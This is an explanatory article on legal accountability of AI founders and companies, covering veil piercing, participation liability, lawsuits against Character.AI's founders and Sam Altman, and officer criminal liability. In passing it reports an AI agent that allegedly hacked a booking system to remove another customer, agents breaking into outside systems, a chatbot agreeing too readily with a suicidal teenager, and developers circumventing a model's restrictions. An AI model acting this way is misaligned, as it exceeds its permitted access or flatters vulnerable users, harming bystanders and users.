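# Personal and institutional accountability for harms from AI products

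## What does it mean to hold a founder, or an institution, accountable?

Accountability for harm from AI products is the body of law, regulation and public pressure that holds people and companies responsible when such a product harms someone. In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, the law professor Martin Petrin lists suits already brought over chatbots linked to delusion and suicide, algorithmic tools implicated in discrimination, and serious crashes of self-driving cars.

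Personal accountability means that a named individual, usually a founder or senior executive, must answer for a harm. Institutional accountability means that the organisation must answer, whoever runs it, through company liability or duties on its processes. A founder here is a person who started the company and often still controls it through office, shares or reputation. Many lawsuits name both the founder and the company as defendants.

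*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An actor is accountable to a forum (a court, a regulator, an oversight committee, sometimes a journalist) when the actor has an enforceable obligation to explain its conduct there and the forum can judge that conduct and perhaps punish the actor. So the claim that someone "should be held accountable" leaves open who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Cooper and colleagues add that a society may hold someone accountable who did not do the damage, because that person has the money to pay, can explain what happened, or is high in the hierarchy, as a corporate officer is.

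### Blame, damages, punishment and regulation

Suppose a patient asks a health service's chatbot a neutral question, receives dangerous medical misinformation, acts on it and falls ill. (The scenario, apart from the illness, comes from *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a study of AI liability.) Four different things can follow, and people tend to conflate them in public debate.

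People can hold someone accountable by blaming them, which doesn't require a court. The sanction is mostly loss of standing. Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, hold that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and acted faultily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, writers frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must pay hides other parts of responsibility, including the duty to give an answer.

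The patient can also sue for damages under civil liability, whose main purpose is to move the cost of the harm from the victim to someone else. Under a negligence rule, the patient must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful, so a company can owe money without deserving blame. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicted that US courts would probably not apply strict liability to AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry has few settled norms for careful practice.

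Criminal liability is punishment by the state, and it normally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Unlike a civil judgment, which an insurer can pay, a prison sentence must be served by the defendant. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, covers prosecutions of both companies and individuals. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fatal fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, alleging that executives knew of the flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Federal prosecutors went after individuals at Backpage, a classified advertising website. Its chief executive and co-founder pleaded guilty, and prosecutors later convicted three more officers, including another co-founder. They had evidence that Backpage staff removed explicit language from prostitution advertisements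 and then published them. That conduct is very different from an AI developer releasing a model whose behaviour surprises even its makers.

Finally, regulators can enforce legal duties through orders, fines and bans, even if nobody has been hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, they can fine a company that fails to disclose certain AI interactions. Some regulators can also bar an individual from serving as a company director, which may end that person's career without directly costing the company money.

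### The company as a separate person

The law treats a company as a person distinct from its owners, a doctrine called corporate personality. The company can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Limited liability goes with this doctrine, and means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

Aron Salomon, a London boot maker, sold his business to a company he had founded, in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family held the rest. The company failed, and the liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. In 1897 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he did not have to, because the debts were the company's and not his. Lawyers still cite the case for this principle.

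Lawyers call this separation the corporate veil. Courts "pierce" it only in cases of abuse, such as when an owner uses the company as a front for fraud or treats its bank account as their own. Even near-total control is not enough, as Salomon's case shows.

The corporate veil protects people as owners, but it does not excuse their own wrongdoing. Under the rule of personal participation, an officer who directs or takes part in a wrong is liable for it, even when acting for the company. A founder who is also chief executive therefore has strong protection as a shareholder but much less for wrongs they direct or take part in as an executive. The next section discusses how far plaintiffs can use this rule against AI founders.

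An employer is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong (vicarious liability). The employee remains liable too, but plaintiffs usually sue the employer because it usually has the money. Petrin points out that corporate liability has traditionally depended on finding some human act or state of mind to attribute to the company, and that with more autonomous AI systems there may be none to find. He wants courts to rely more on duties that the company owes directly, as an organisation.

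An AI company is often several legal entities. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new AI laws. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's frontier AI statute and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to one of those duties has to identify the right entity first.

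Individuals can be liable for what they did or for the post they hold. A chief executive who tells staff to skip a safety test is liable for their own conduct. If staff skip the test without the chief executive's knowledge, the chief executive is liable only if the law attaches a duty to the office itself, as US food and drug law and British banking regulation do in different ways. Liability for conduct is fairer to the individual, but it gives leaders some reason not to find out what their staff are doing. Tying liability to the post removes that reason, though it sometimes punishes a person who did nothing that most people would call wrong.

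### How a model reaches the public

The steps below show who does what under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks. The job titles are generic because the document often uses "we" instead of naming a role.

1. Researchers gather data and train the model.
2. Evaluators run automated tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
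3. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report. It can ask for deeper study, for example by outside experts or in a laboratory, and it judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.
4. If it has, engineers add safeguards (training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring of users) and describe in a Safeguards Report how well these work and what risk remains.
5. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, more testing, or release on different terms.
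6. The chief executive, or a person whom the chief executive designates, decides.
7. Product staff put the model into service. Other teams monitor its use and investigate incidents.

The chief executive can overrule the experts at step six. The *Preparedness Framework* gives "OpenAI Leadership" all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the expert panel's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the panel. Only the board of directors ranks above the chief executive, and it may reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris that the board's safety committee can also delay a release until concerns are resolved.

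Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead with a model. They decide after internal experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to elect directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models already pose the same danger.

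An investigator who arrives a year after a release may find that the rules and the teams have changed. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework* because a model called Astra had come close to the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A day earlier, Constantin had covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its risk-testing team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate controls for research, staff use and public release.

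### The problem of many hands

In the earlier example of the patient and the chatbot, the researchers chose the data, the evaluators tested for bioweapons risks but not for bad medical advice, the panel recommended release, the chief executive agreed, and then a different organisation gave patients access to the model. Each of them contributed something, and it is hard to say which of them harmed the patient.

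In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands, which arises when so many officials contribute to a government policy that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The two usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group, but Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each individual's action helped cause the result and whether that person acted willingly.

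Thompson (2014) argued in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that individual responsibility for an organisation's failures is easier to assign than one might expect if the question is narrow enough. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but possible to name several people who failed to take the usual precautions while drilling the well. Executives can also be responsible without having foreseen a particular subordinate's particular lapse, because some patterns of failure are so common that a competent official should expect them. Even so, he conceded, the harm in a large disaster can exceed the sum of everything that individuals did wrong. He therefore proposed that after a failure, an organisation should appoint specific people to oversee the defective structure, so that everyone knows who is answerable if it fails again.

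Computing makes the problem worse, as Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable "bugs", the temptation to blame the computer, and licence terms that let firms own software without accepting liability for it.

All four persist in machine learning. In the medical chatbot case, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the causal chain includes the design decision about when to answer, the model's tendency to invent facts and the choice to deploy it in a high-risk setting, but it cannot be traced to a specific parameter or configuration decision. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, as Just Security recounts. They charged the backup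 driver, who was the person closest to the event and had been distracted by a streaming device, but had not designed any of the system.

The people who contribute to a harm can also work for different firms. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The model's maker, the cloud host, the company that configured the agent and the user could each blame the others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. It can arise without bad faith. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that a supplier may withhold information about a risk for commercial reasons, may not know that it created one, or may supply a component that becomes dangerous only when combined with someone else's.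 The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm.

Philip Pettit has claimed that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, a "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are too quick and result mainly from the method used to reach them. If Pettit is right, a rule that reaches only individuals will sometimes find nobody to hold accountable, however good the investigation.

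### Why a founder is not an ordinary manager

A board can dismiss a professional chief executive it hired, but in practice it may be unable to dismiss a founder. Many technology companies give their founders a class of shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, while owning a much smaller part of its value. Since shareholders elect directors, a founder in that position can replace the board, which is the only body above the chief executive in the release chain.

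A founder can have control without holding a majority of the votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, a co-founder with no controlling stake. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days.

Customers, journalists and legislators also often identify a founder with the company and its products, so a scandal hurts a founder more than it would hurt a hired manager, whichever employee made the mistake. Rules that assign responsibility by job title can miss a founder who gives up the title of chief executive but keeps voting control and still decides what the company releases.

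### The case for each side

The case for personal accountability begins with the fact that people inside a company make its decisions. The written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic identify who accepts the remaining risk of a release. A fine on the company falls on shareholders, many of whom had no say, while a founder who faces personal loss has a reason to stop a bad release and the power to do it. Thompson adds that holding only the organisation accountable is unfair, because it blames or excuses all its members equally, whatever each of them did. He also thinks people learn little from impersonal findings. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals and listed a "failure of imagination" among its main findings, which gave reformers almost no guidance on whose job to redesign.

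Defenders of institutional accountability argue that the harm came from the whole release process, and that a new chief executive inherits the same tests, deadlines and commercial pressures. The company also has the money to compensate victims and the authority to change how its staff work, and it will usually still exist after the founder leaves. Petrin finds that courts hearing AI cases already look mainly at how the organisation behaved. He expects their rulings to affect boards indirectly, since a lost lawsuit puts directors on notice that they must pay attention. Blaming one person can also shield others. Thompson, who insists on individual responsibility, observes that a leader who ceremonially "takes responsibility" seldom suffers much, and that the search for others who were responsible often stops there.

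## Can founders be made to pay under existing law?

In the United States, a plaintiff can hold a founder personally liable in two ways. One is to pierce the corporate veil, which makes the founder liable for the company's debt. The other is to prove that the founder personally took part in the wrong, which makes the founder liable for their own conduct. Families and state governments have tried both against the founders of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots that play characters, and against Sam Altman of OpenAI. Some of these cases have settled and the rest are unfinished. No reported decision has yet ordered an AI founder to pay for harm caused by a chatbot. Personal participation looks like the stronger route, but it depends on evidence of what the founder did, which outsiders rarely have when they sue.

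### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a chatbot company loses a wrongful death case and can't pay. To collect from an owner in Florida, the family would have to prove that:

1. the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence (lawyers call such an owner the company's alter ego);
2. the owner used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose; and
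3. this misuse of the corporate form injured the family.

Other states word the test differently. California courts ask whether the owner and the company share so much that they are no longer really separate, and whether it would be unjust to treat the company's acts as the company's alone. Kentucky's Supreme Court set out a similar test in *Inter-Tel Technologies v. Linn Station Properties* (2012), which requires both that the owner dominate the company and that treating the two as separate would help a fraud or promote injustice.

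Under any of these tests, judges mostly look at whether the owner mixed personal and company funds, gave the company far too little capital, or ignored formalities such as board meetings. They give little weight to whether the product was dangerous. Veil piercing is therefore poorly suited to a well-funded AI developer with outside investors, a board and proper accounts, even if it released a model recklessly.

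Liability under the participation rule does not depend on ownership. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a leading California case, a condominium resident had put up outside lights because of crime in the complex. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to take them down, and an intruder raped and robbed her on the night she switched them off. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally, even though they had acted for the association. Under that decision, a plaintiff must show either that the director or officer authorised, directed or took part in the harmful conduct, or that they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly did nothing about it. In both cases, the plaintiff must also show that a prudent person who knew what the director or officer knew at the time would have acted differently.

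A senior title alone doesn't make a founder personally liable. In *White v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), a Florida appeal court required personal fault, not just general responsibility for running things. Consumer protection law is somewhat looser. When the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, sues over a deceptive practice, it can hold individuals liable if they took part directly or had authority to control the practice. To make them pay, it must also show that they had some knowledge of the deception. Many state statutes follow the federal model, and state attorneys general use the commission's wording when they sue founders.

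OpenAI's release process shows how the participation rule would work for an AI company. Its chief executive makes the final decision on a release after an expert panel makes a recommendation, so he clearly takes part in the release. The dispute would be over whether he acted carelessly. A chief executive who followed the panel's advice can argue that any prudent person would have done the same. That is much harder to argue for one who overruled the panel, which is why plaintiffs emphasize the claim that Altman overruled his safety staff.

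Before either test matters, the court needs jurisdiction over the founder. A founder who lives in California may have done nothing in Florida except run a company whose product people use there. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman sued the chief executive of the company that owned 7-Eleven, who lived in Texas, over a crime at a Florida shop. Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the decisions he made elsewhere on the company's behalf did not give Florida's courts jurisdiction over him personally, though it left room for suits over fraud or other intentional misconduct.

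### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He became attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones* and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

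In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the main ruling, its *Order* (2025) on the defendants' motions to dismiss. Judges at this stage assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether they would support a claim. Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas built a chatbot model called LaMDA as engineers at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal and hired both founders back.

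The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the US Constitution's due process clause gave the court jurisdiction directly. She relied instead on an exception that extends a court's jurisdiction over a company to a founder who is the company's alter ego. So she had to meet the three-part veil-piercing test to keep the founders in the case, before the court considered whether they had harmed her son.

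Judge Anne Conway set a demanding standard. Florida courts do not treat a company as its owners' alter ego merely because one or two people own and control its stock, she wrote, and the owners must have misused the corporate form. Garcia's complaint had never used the phrase "alter ego". It did contain allegations that "conceivably could support" the theory:

- The founders formulated, directed or controlled the company's practices, or had the authority to.
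- They personally coded and designed a substantial portion of the model and directed employees in the conduct at issue.
- They formed the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and then went back to Google in a deal that left only a shell of a company behind.

Writing the code yourself is good evidence of personal participation but little evidence that you abused the corporate form, since plenty of honest founders write code. The claims about avoiding Google's rules and leaving a shell behind come closer to showing an improper purpose, but both have weaknesses. Character Technologies had raised $193 million from investors, which suggests a real company with interests beyond its founders'. And people routinely set up companies to take risks that their old employers declined, which is much of the reason limited liability exists. Judge Conway did not decide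 any of this, and neither side had given her evidence on it. The founders said they hadn't realised that Garcia was making an alter-ego argument, and their sworn statements did not address it.

Judge Conway therefore denied the founders' motion without prejudice, so they could bring it again after Garcia had 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction. The founders also objected that Garcia had lumped all the defendants together without specifying who did what. Judge Conway called the complaint "not a model of clarity" but allowed it. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead, including product liability and deceptive trade practices.

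The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, wrote in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the court had jurisdiction over the founders because of their "personal involvement" in Character.AI. The judge had only postponed that question, and the test she had set out for answering it was about abuse of the corporate form.

In December 2025, Capriel reported in *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues* that Garcia was opposing a co-founder's attempt to leave the case, arguing that he had controlled the company so thoroughly that it was his alter ego. On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. According to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New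 York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether either founder paid anything.

Garcia might have avoided the dispute over jurisdiction by suing in California, where both founders live. She would then have needed only to show that they personally took part, which she had alleged in some detail.

### Kentucky's suit against the same founders

On 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing in Florida, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas in its own state court. A family's settlement doesn't bind a state that sues to protect its residents, so an attorney general can still sue founders who have settled with every private plaintiff.

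The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the company's practices. This is the Federal Trade Commission's standard wording, which Garcia had also used. Kentucky describes Shazeer as the former chief executive, a majority shareholder and the central technical architect of the product, and De Freitas as the former president and one of the technical leads. It alleges that both personally coded and designed a substantial part of the model.

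Kentucky makes a more specific case about what the founders knew. Google had kept LaMDA from the public over unresolved safety concerns, and Kentucky argues that the founders, as two of the project's principal engineers, must have known why. It quotes Shazeer saying in a 2023 interview that large companies worry about launching "products that can say anything" and that a start-up can move faster. In the same interview he said he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". In another, he compared the field to chemistry in the days of alchemy. These quotations help to show participation because they are a founder's own account of a decision to release early. They don't prove that the founders foresaw the particular harm, and a jury could hear them as ordinary start-up talk.

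The state also pleads alter ego, asserting that each defendant acted as the "agent, servant, partner, joint venturer, and/or alter ego" of the others and that together they formed a single enterprise. Those paragraphs contain no facts about mixed funds or inadequate capital. If the case against the founders succeeds, it will probably be because of what they did as engineers and executives. Any money Kentucky wins from them could matter more than it expected when it sued, because Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

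### Why the claims against Mark Zuckerberg failed

Lawsuits against social media companies are the best guide to how judges treat the participation argument against a famous founder. Many families sued Meta and other platforms in federal court in Oakland, California, alleging that the products had harmed their children. Some also sued Zuckerberg personally, claiming that he knew of the dangers and concealed them.

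Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Zuckerberg twice in 2024. In April she rejected the argument that his fame, public statements and superior knowledge of the products gave him a personal duty to tell users about the risks. She reasoned that such a rule would require disclosure from anyone the public recognises. In November she rejected the argument that he was liable as an officer who took part in Meta's concealment. She found that the families suing him and Meta had not alleged enough about what he himself did to hide the risks, and that controlling the company was not enough by itself. The claims against Meta continued.

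Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, but under the rulings that control is not enough to make him personally liable. A plaintiff might still succeed with evidence of a specific order, email or meeting. The rulings also dealt with concealment, which requires an act of hiding or a duty to speak, so a claim that a founder was careless in approving a product would raise different questions.

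New Mexico, which sued Meta over child safety in state court, also failed to keep Zuckerberg as a defendant. In 2024 the judge dismissed him from the case but let the claims against the company proceed.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers has also dismissed personal claims against Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, according to Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed*. That case was about OpenAI's name and did not involve harm to users.

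### Altman and the launch of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. They alleged that Altman had moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. According to MLex's *OpenAI* case summary, they argue that ChatGPT was badly designed and lacked proper warnings, and bring these claims under both strict liability and negligence. They are also suing for wrongful death and breach of California's law against unfair business practices.

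In June, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeated the allegation. The state seeks to hold Altman "personally liable" for reckless and willful conduct as founder and chief executive. It alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google's release, and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. It also alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time, and that he has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production.

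This allegation identifies a specific act of the kind missing from the case against Zuckerberg, with a decision, a date and a group of people who objected. If it is true, Altman directed the conduct at issue against the advice of people who knew more about the risk, and plaintiffs might be able to satisfy both parts of the California participation test.

Florida has so far offered little evidence that Altman overruled anyone. The state makes all its allegations "upon information and belief", except those about the defendants' public statements. It cites no witness, email or document to show that he did so. The press report it cites next to the allegation supports a different claim, made by an employee, that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Florida has better evidence that OpenAI rushed. It quotes an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team, which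 tests for catastrophic risks, that the testing was "squeezed". Much of its wider portrait of Altman comes from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026.

Even with proof that Altman overruled his staff, a family would have to show that the missing tests would have changed the outcome. The preparedness team looked for dangers such as help with weapons. Another month of that work might not have revealed that the model would agree too readily with a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages. Florida alleges that staff wanted time to look for harm to users more generally, so the issue could depend on what they asked to test.

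Florida names Altman in nine of its ten counts. The exception is fraudulent misrepresentation, which is brought against OpenAI alone and based on the company's advertising. The counts against Altman include negligence, gross negligence, public nuisance and four under the state's deceptive trade practices law, which carries penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Two others are for strict product liability. These may be the hardest to win against an individual, because strict liability usually applies to whoever makes or sells the product, which here is the company.

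#### What OpenAI and Altman have answered

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to his parents' suit, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Because this defence rests on causation and the user's conduct, it would protect Altman as well as the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Washington Post in 2024 that the company had not cut corners on safety for the launch, but acknowledged that it had been stressful for its teams. Altman has defended learning from real use. Florida quotes him saying in April 2025 that the way to learn to build safe systems is to deploy them "while the stakes are relatively low".

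Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, as reported in Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The first dispute was over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). One of Florida's counts relies on the federal children's privacy law, which gave OpenAI a basis for the move. Florida had said that it was bringing no federal claims and was using the federal law only to show what counts as an unfair practice under state law. In September a federal judge agreed that a state consumer claim based on a breach of federal law did not give the court jurisdiction, and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

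Later that month Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that the state has also widened its investigation to consider criminal charges.

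A Florida court may not have jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California. Florida alleges that he personally approved deceptive conduct that reached its residents, which looks like an attempt to bring him under the exception for intentional misconduct in *Doe v. Thompson*. If a judge reads the complaint as alleging only bad decisions made in San Francisco, the judge could dismiss Altman from the case without ruling on the GPT-4o launch.

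#### The coordinated California cases

Jurisdiction is not a problem in California, where the Raines and many other families have sued. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases into one proceeding, JCCP 5431 (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). They include suits by parents of people who died by suicide, by users who allege psychological harm, and by a bank acting as executor for a woman whose son killed her. OpenAI and Altman supported the coordination, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a single trial judge took over. In the meantime, he barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, the stage at which Altman would normally seek to be dismissed from the cases.

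The cases against Altman raise the same difficulty as the claims against Zuckerberg, where the Oakland judge wanted to know what the founder himself had done. In their request for coordination, the lawyers for seven of the families mostly describe what "Defendants" did, treating Altman and three OpenAI entities as one. The Florida federal judge did, however, tolerate that style of pleading in *Garcia*.

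Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), filed in July for a user named Scott Winters, has since named a wider group of defendants: three OpenAI companies, Altman, up to ten unnamed employees and up to ten unnamed investors. California lets plaintiffs name "John Doe" defendants as placeholders for people whose role they expect to learn about from the company's documents. Investors will be much harder to hold liable than Altman, because investing in a company is what limited liability protects.

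No reported decision has yet resolved whether Altman is personally liable for harm from ChatGPT. The families suing OpenAI were still pressing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### A conviction in Shanghai

A Chinese court has held AI developers personally responsible, though in a criminal case and for a very different kind of harm. Alien Chat was a companion app whose users chatted with AI characters, often sexually. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

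The case depended on the court's finding that the developers, who had built the app on another company's language model, wrote instructions that got around the model's restrictions so that it would keep producing obscene text. They had collected more than 3 million yuan (about $400,000) in membership fees. The developers appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai heard the appeal in January 2026 and adjourned without a decision. Their lawyers argued that the instructions were meant to make the characters livelier. Chinese lawyers have debated whether a developer "produces" text that a model writes in reply to a user's own prompts.

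Alien Chat was tiny compared with OpenAI, and its developers wrote the instructions themselves, so responsibility was not spread across many people. A prosecutor only had to link two people to a few lines of text and a stream of payments. The case is a poor guide to the liability of a founder who approves a release on the advice of several teams. But it suggests that founders of small AI companies face far more legal risk than founders of large ones, even though a large company's product can harm far more people.

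### What plaintiffs gain by naming a founder

No AI founder is known to have paid a judgment, but plaintiffs' lawyers still sue founders, partly to get documents. A company has to hand over its records whether or not its founder is a defendant, but a founder who is a party also has to search personal phones, notes and messages. Brockman was a defendant in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, and his private diary became evidence at the 2026 trial. Florida then quoted the diary in its complaint, including an entry in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Naming the founders also helped Garcia get evidence. Judge Conway gave her 90 days to gather evidence about their relationship with the company, on a theory that her complaint hadn't mentioned.

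Suing a chief executive personally can also help plaintiffs get the executive's testimony. US courts often protect top executives from questioning under oath unless they have unique knowledge of the facts, a rule lawyers call the apex doctrine. A chief executive who is a defendant accused of making the key decision has little chance of using it. But the gain is smaller than it seems, because plaintiffs can sometimes get the testimony anyway. Zuckerberg testified before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 in a social media addiction case, long after the Oakland judge had released him from the federal cases.

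Naming a founder probably also adds pressure to settle. A founder has a reputation to lose, may want a separate lawyer, and can hurt the company by arguing that somebody else made the decision. The Character.AI settlements covered both founders, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. By then, product liability claims over a child's death had survived the company's and Google's motions to dismiss, and both companies might well have settled even if the founders had not been named.

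Finally, a founder's liability gives victims someone else to collect from if the company runs out of money. This hardly matters for OpenAI today, but at a smaller company it can decide whether victims get anything. However, the company or its insurer may end up paying a judgment against the founder. Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, lets a company cover its officers' legal costs and damages if they acted in good faith (indemnification), and companies buy directors' and officers' insurance for the same purpose. The founder can lose this cover if their conduct was bad enough.

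Despite these advantages, suing founders can add a long dispute over jurisdiction. Garcia spent much of 2025 arguing about whether the founders belonged in a Florida court, and she had no ruling on it when the case settled. Plaintiffs who want to change a company's behaviour rather than win damages can avoid that dispute by suing only the company. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names no executive. The groups lose little by leaving executives out, because a court order against a company generally also binds officers who know about it. But an order that names a founder would still apply if that person moved to another company, and Florida has asked for one against Altman.

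## When can executives be punished for what their organisation did?

Florida is considering criminal charges over ChatGPT as well as suing for damages. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to prove against an executive when a model did something nobody intended.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine in US food and drug law lets a court convict an officer who had the power to prevent an offence and failed to, even if the officer never knew about it. Courts accept the doctrine only for a small class of offences with light penalties, and prosecutors seldom use it. No US statute applies it to AI models in general.

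### A crime without guilty knowledge

The doctrine dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Two shipments were mislabelled and a third was adulterated. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a misdemeanour for "any person" to ship such drugs, and prosecutors charged both the company and Joseph Dotterweich, its president and general manager. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. He received a $500 fine on each of three counts and 60 days' probation.

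An appeal court overturned the conviction because it thought only the company had broken the law. The Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a company can act only through people, and that if officers were immune, a dishonest firm could treat its fines as a licence fee. The Court held that everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty, but left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees that covered.

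In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court set out what the government has to prove. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found a similar problem in Baltimore in late 1971, and the FDA wrote to him again. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates".

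Under *Park*, the case against an officer has three parts:

1. The company broke the Act, whether or not anyone meant to.
2. The officer's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
3. The officer didn't do so.

An officer can argue that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation. If they offer some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they could have prevented it. The Court added that the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible".

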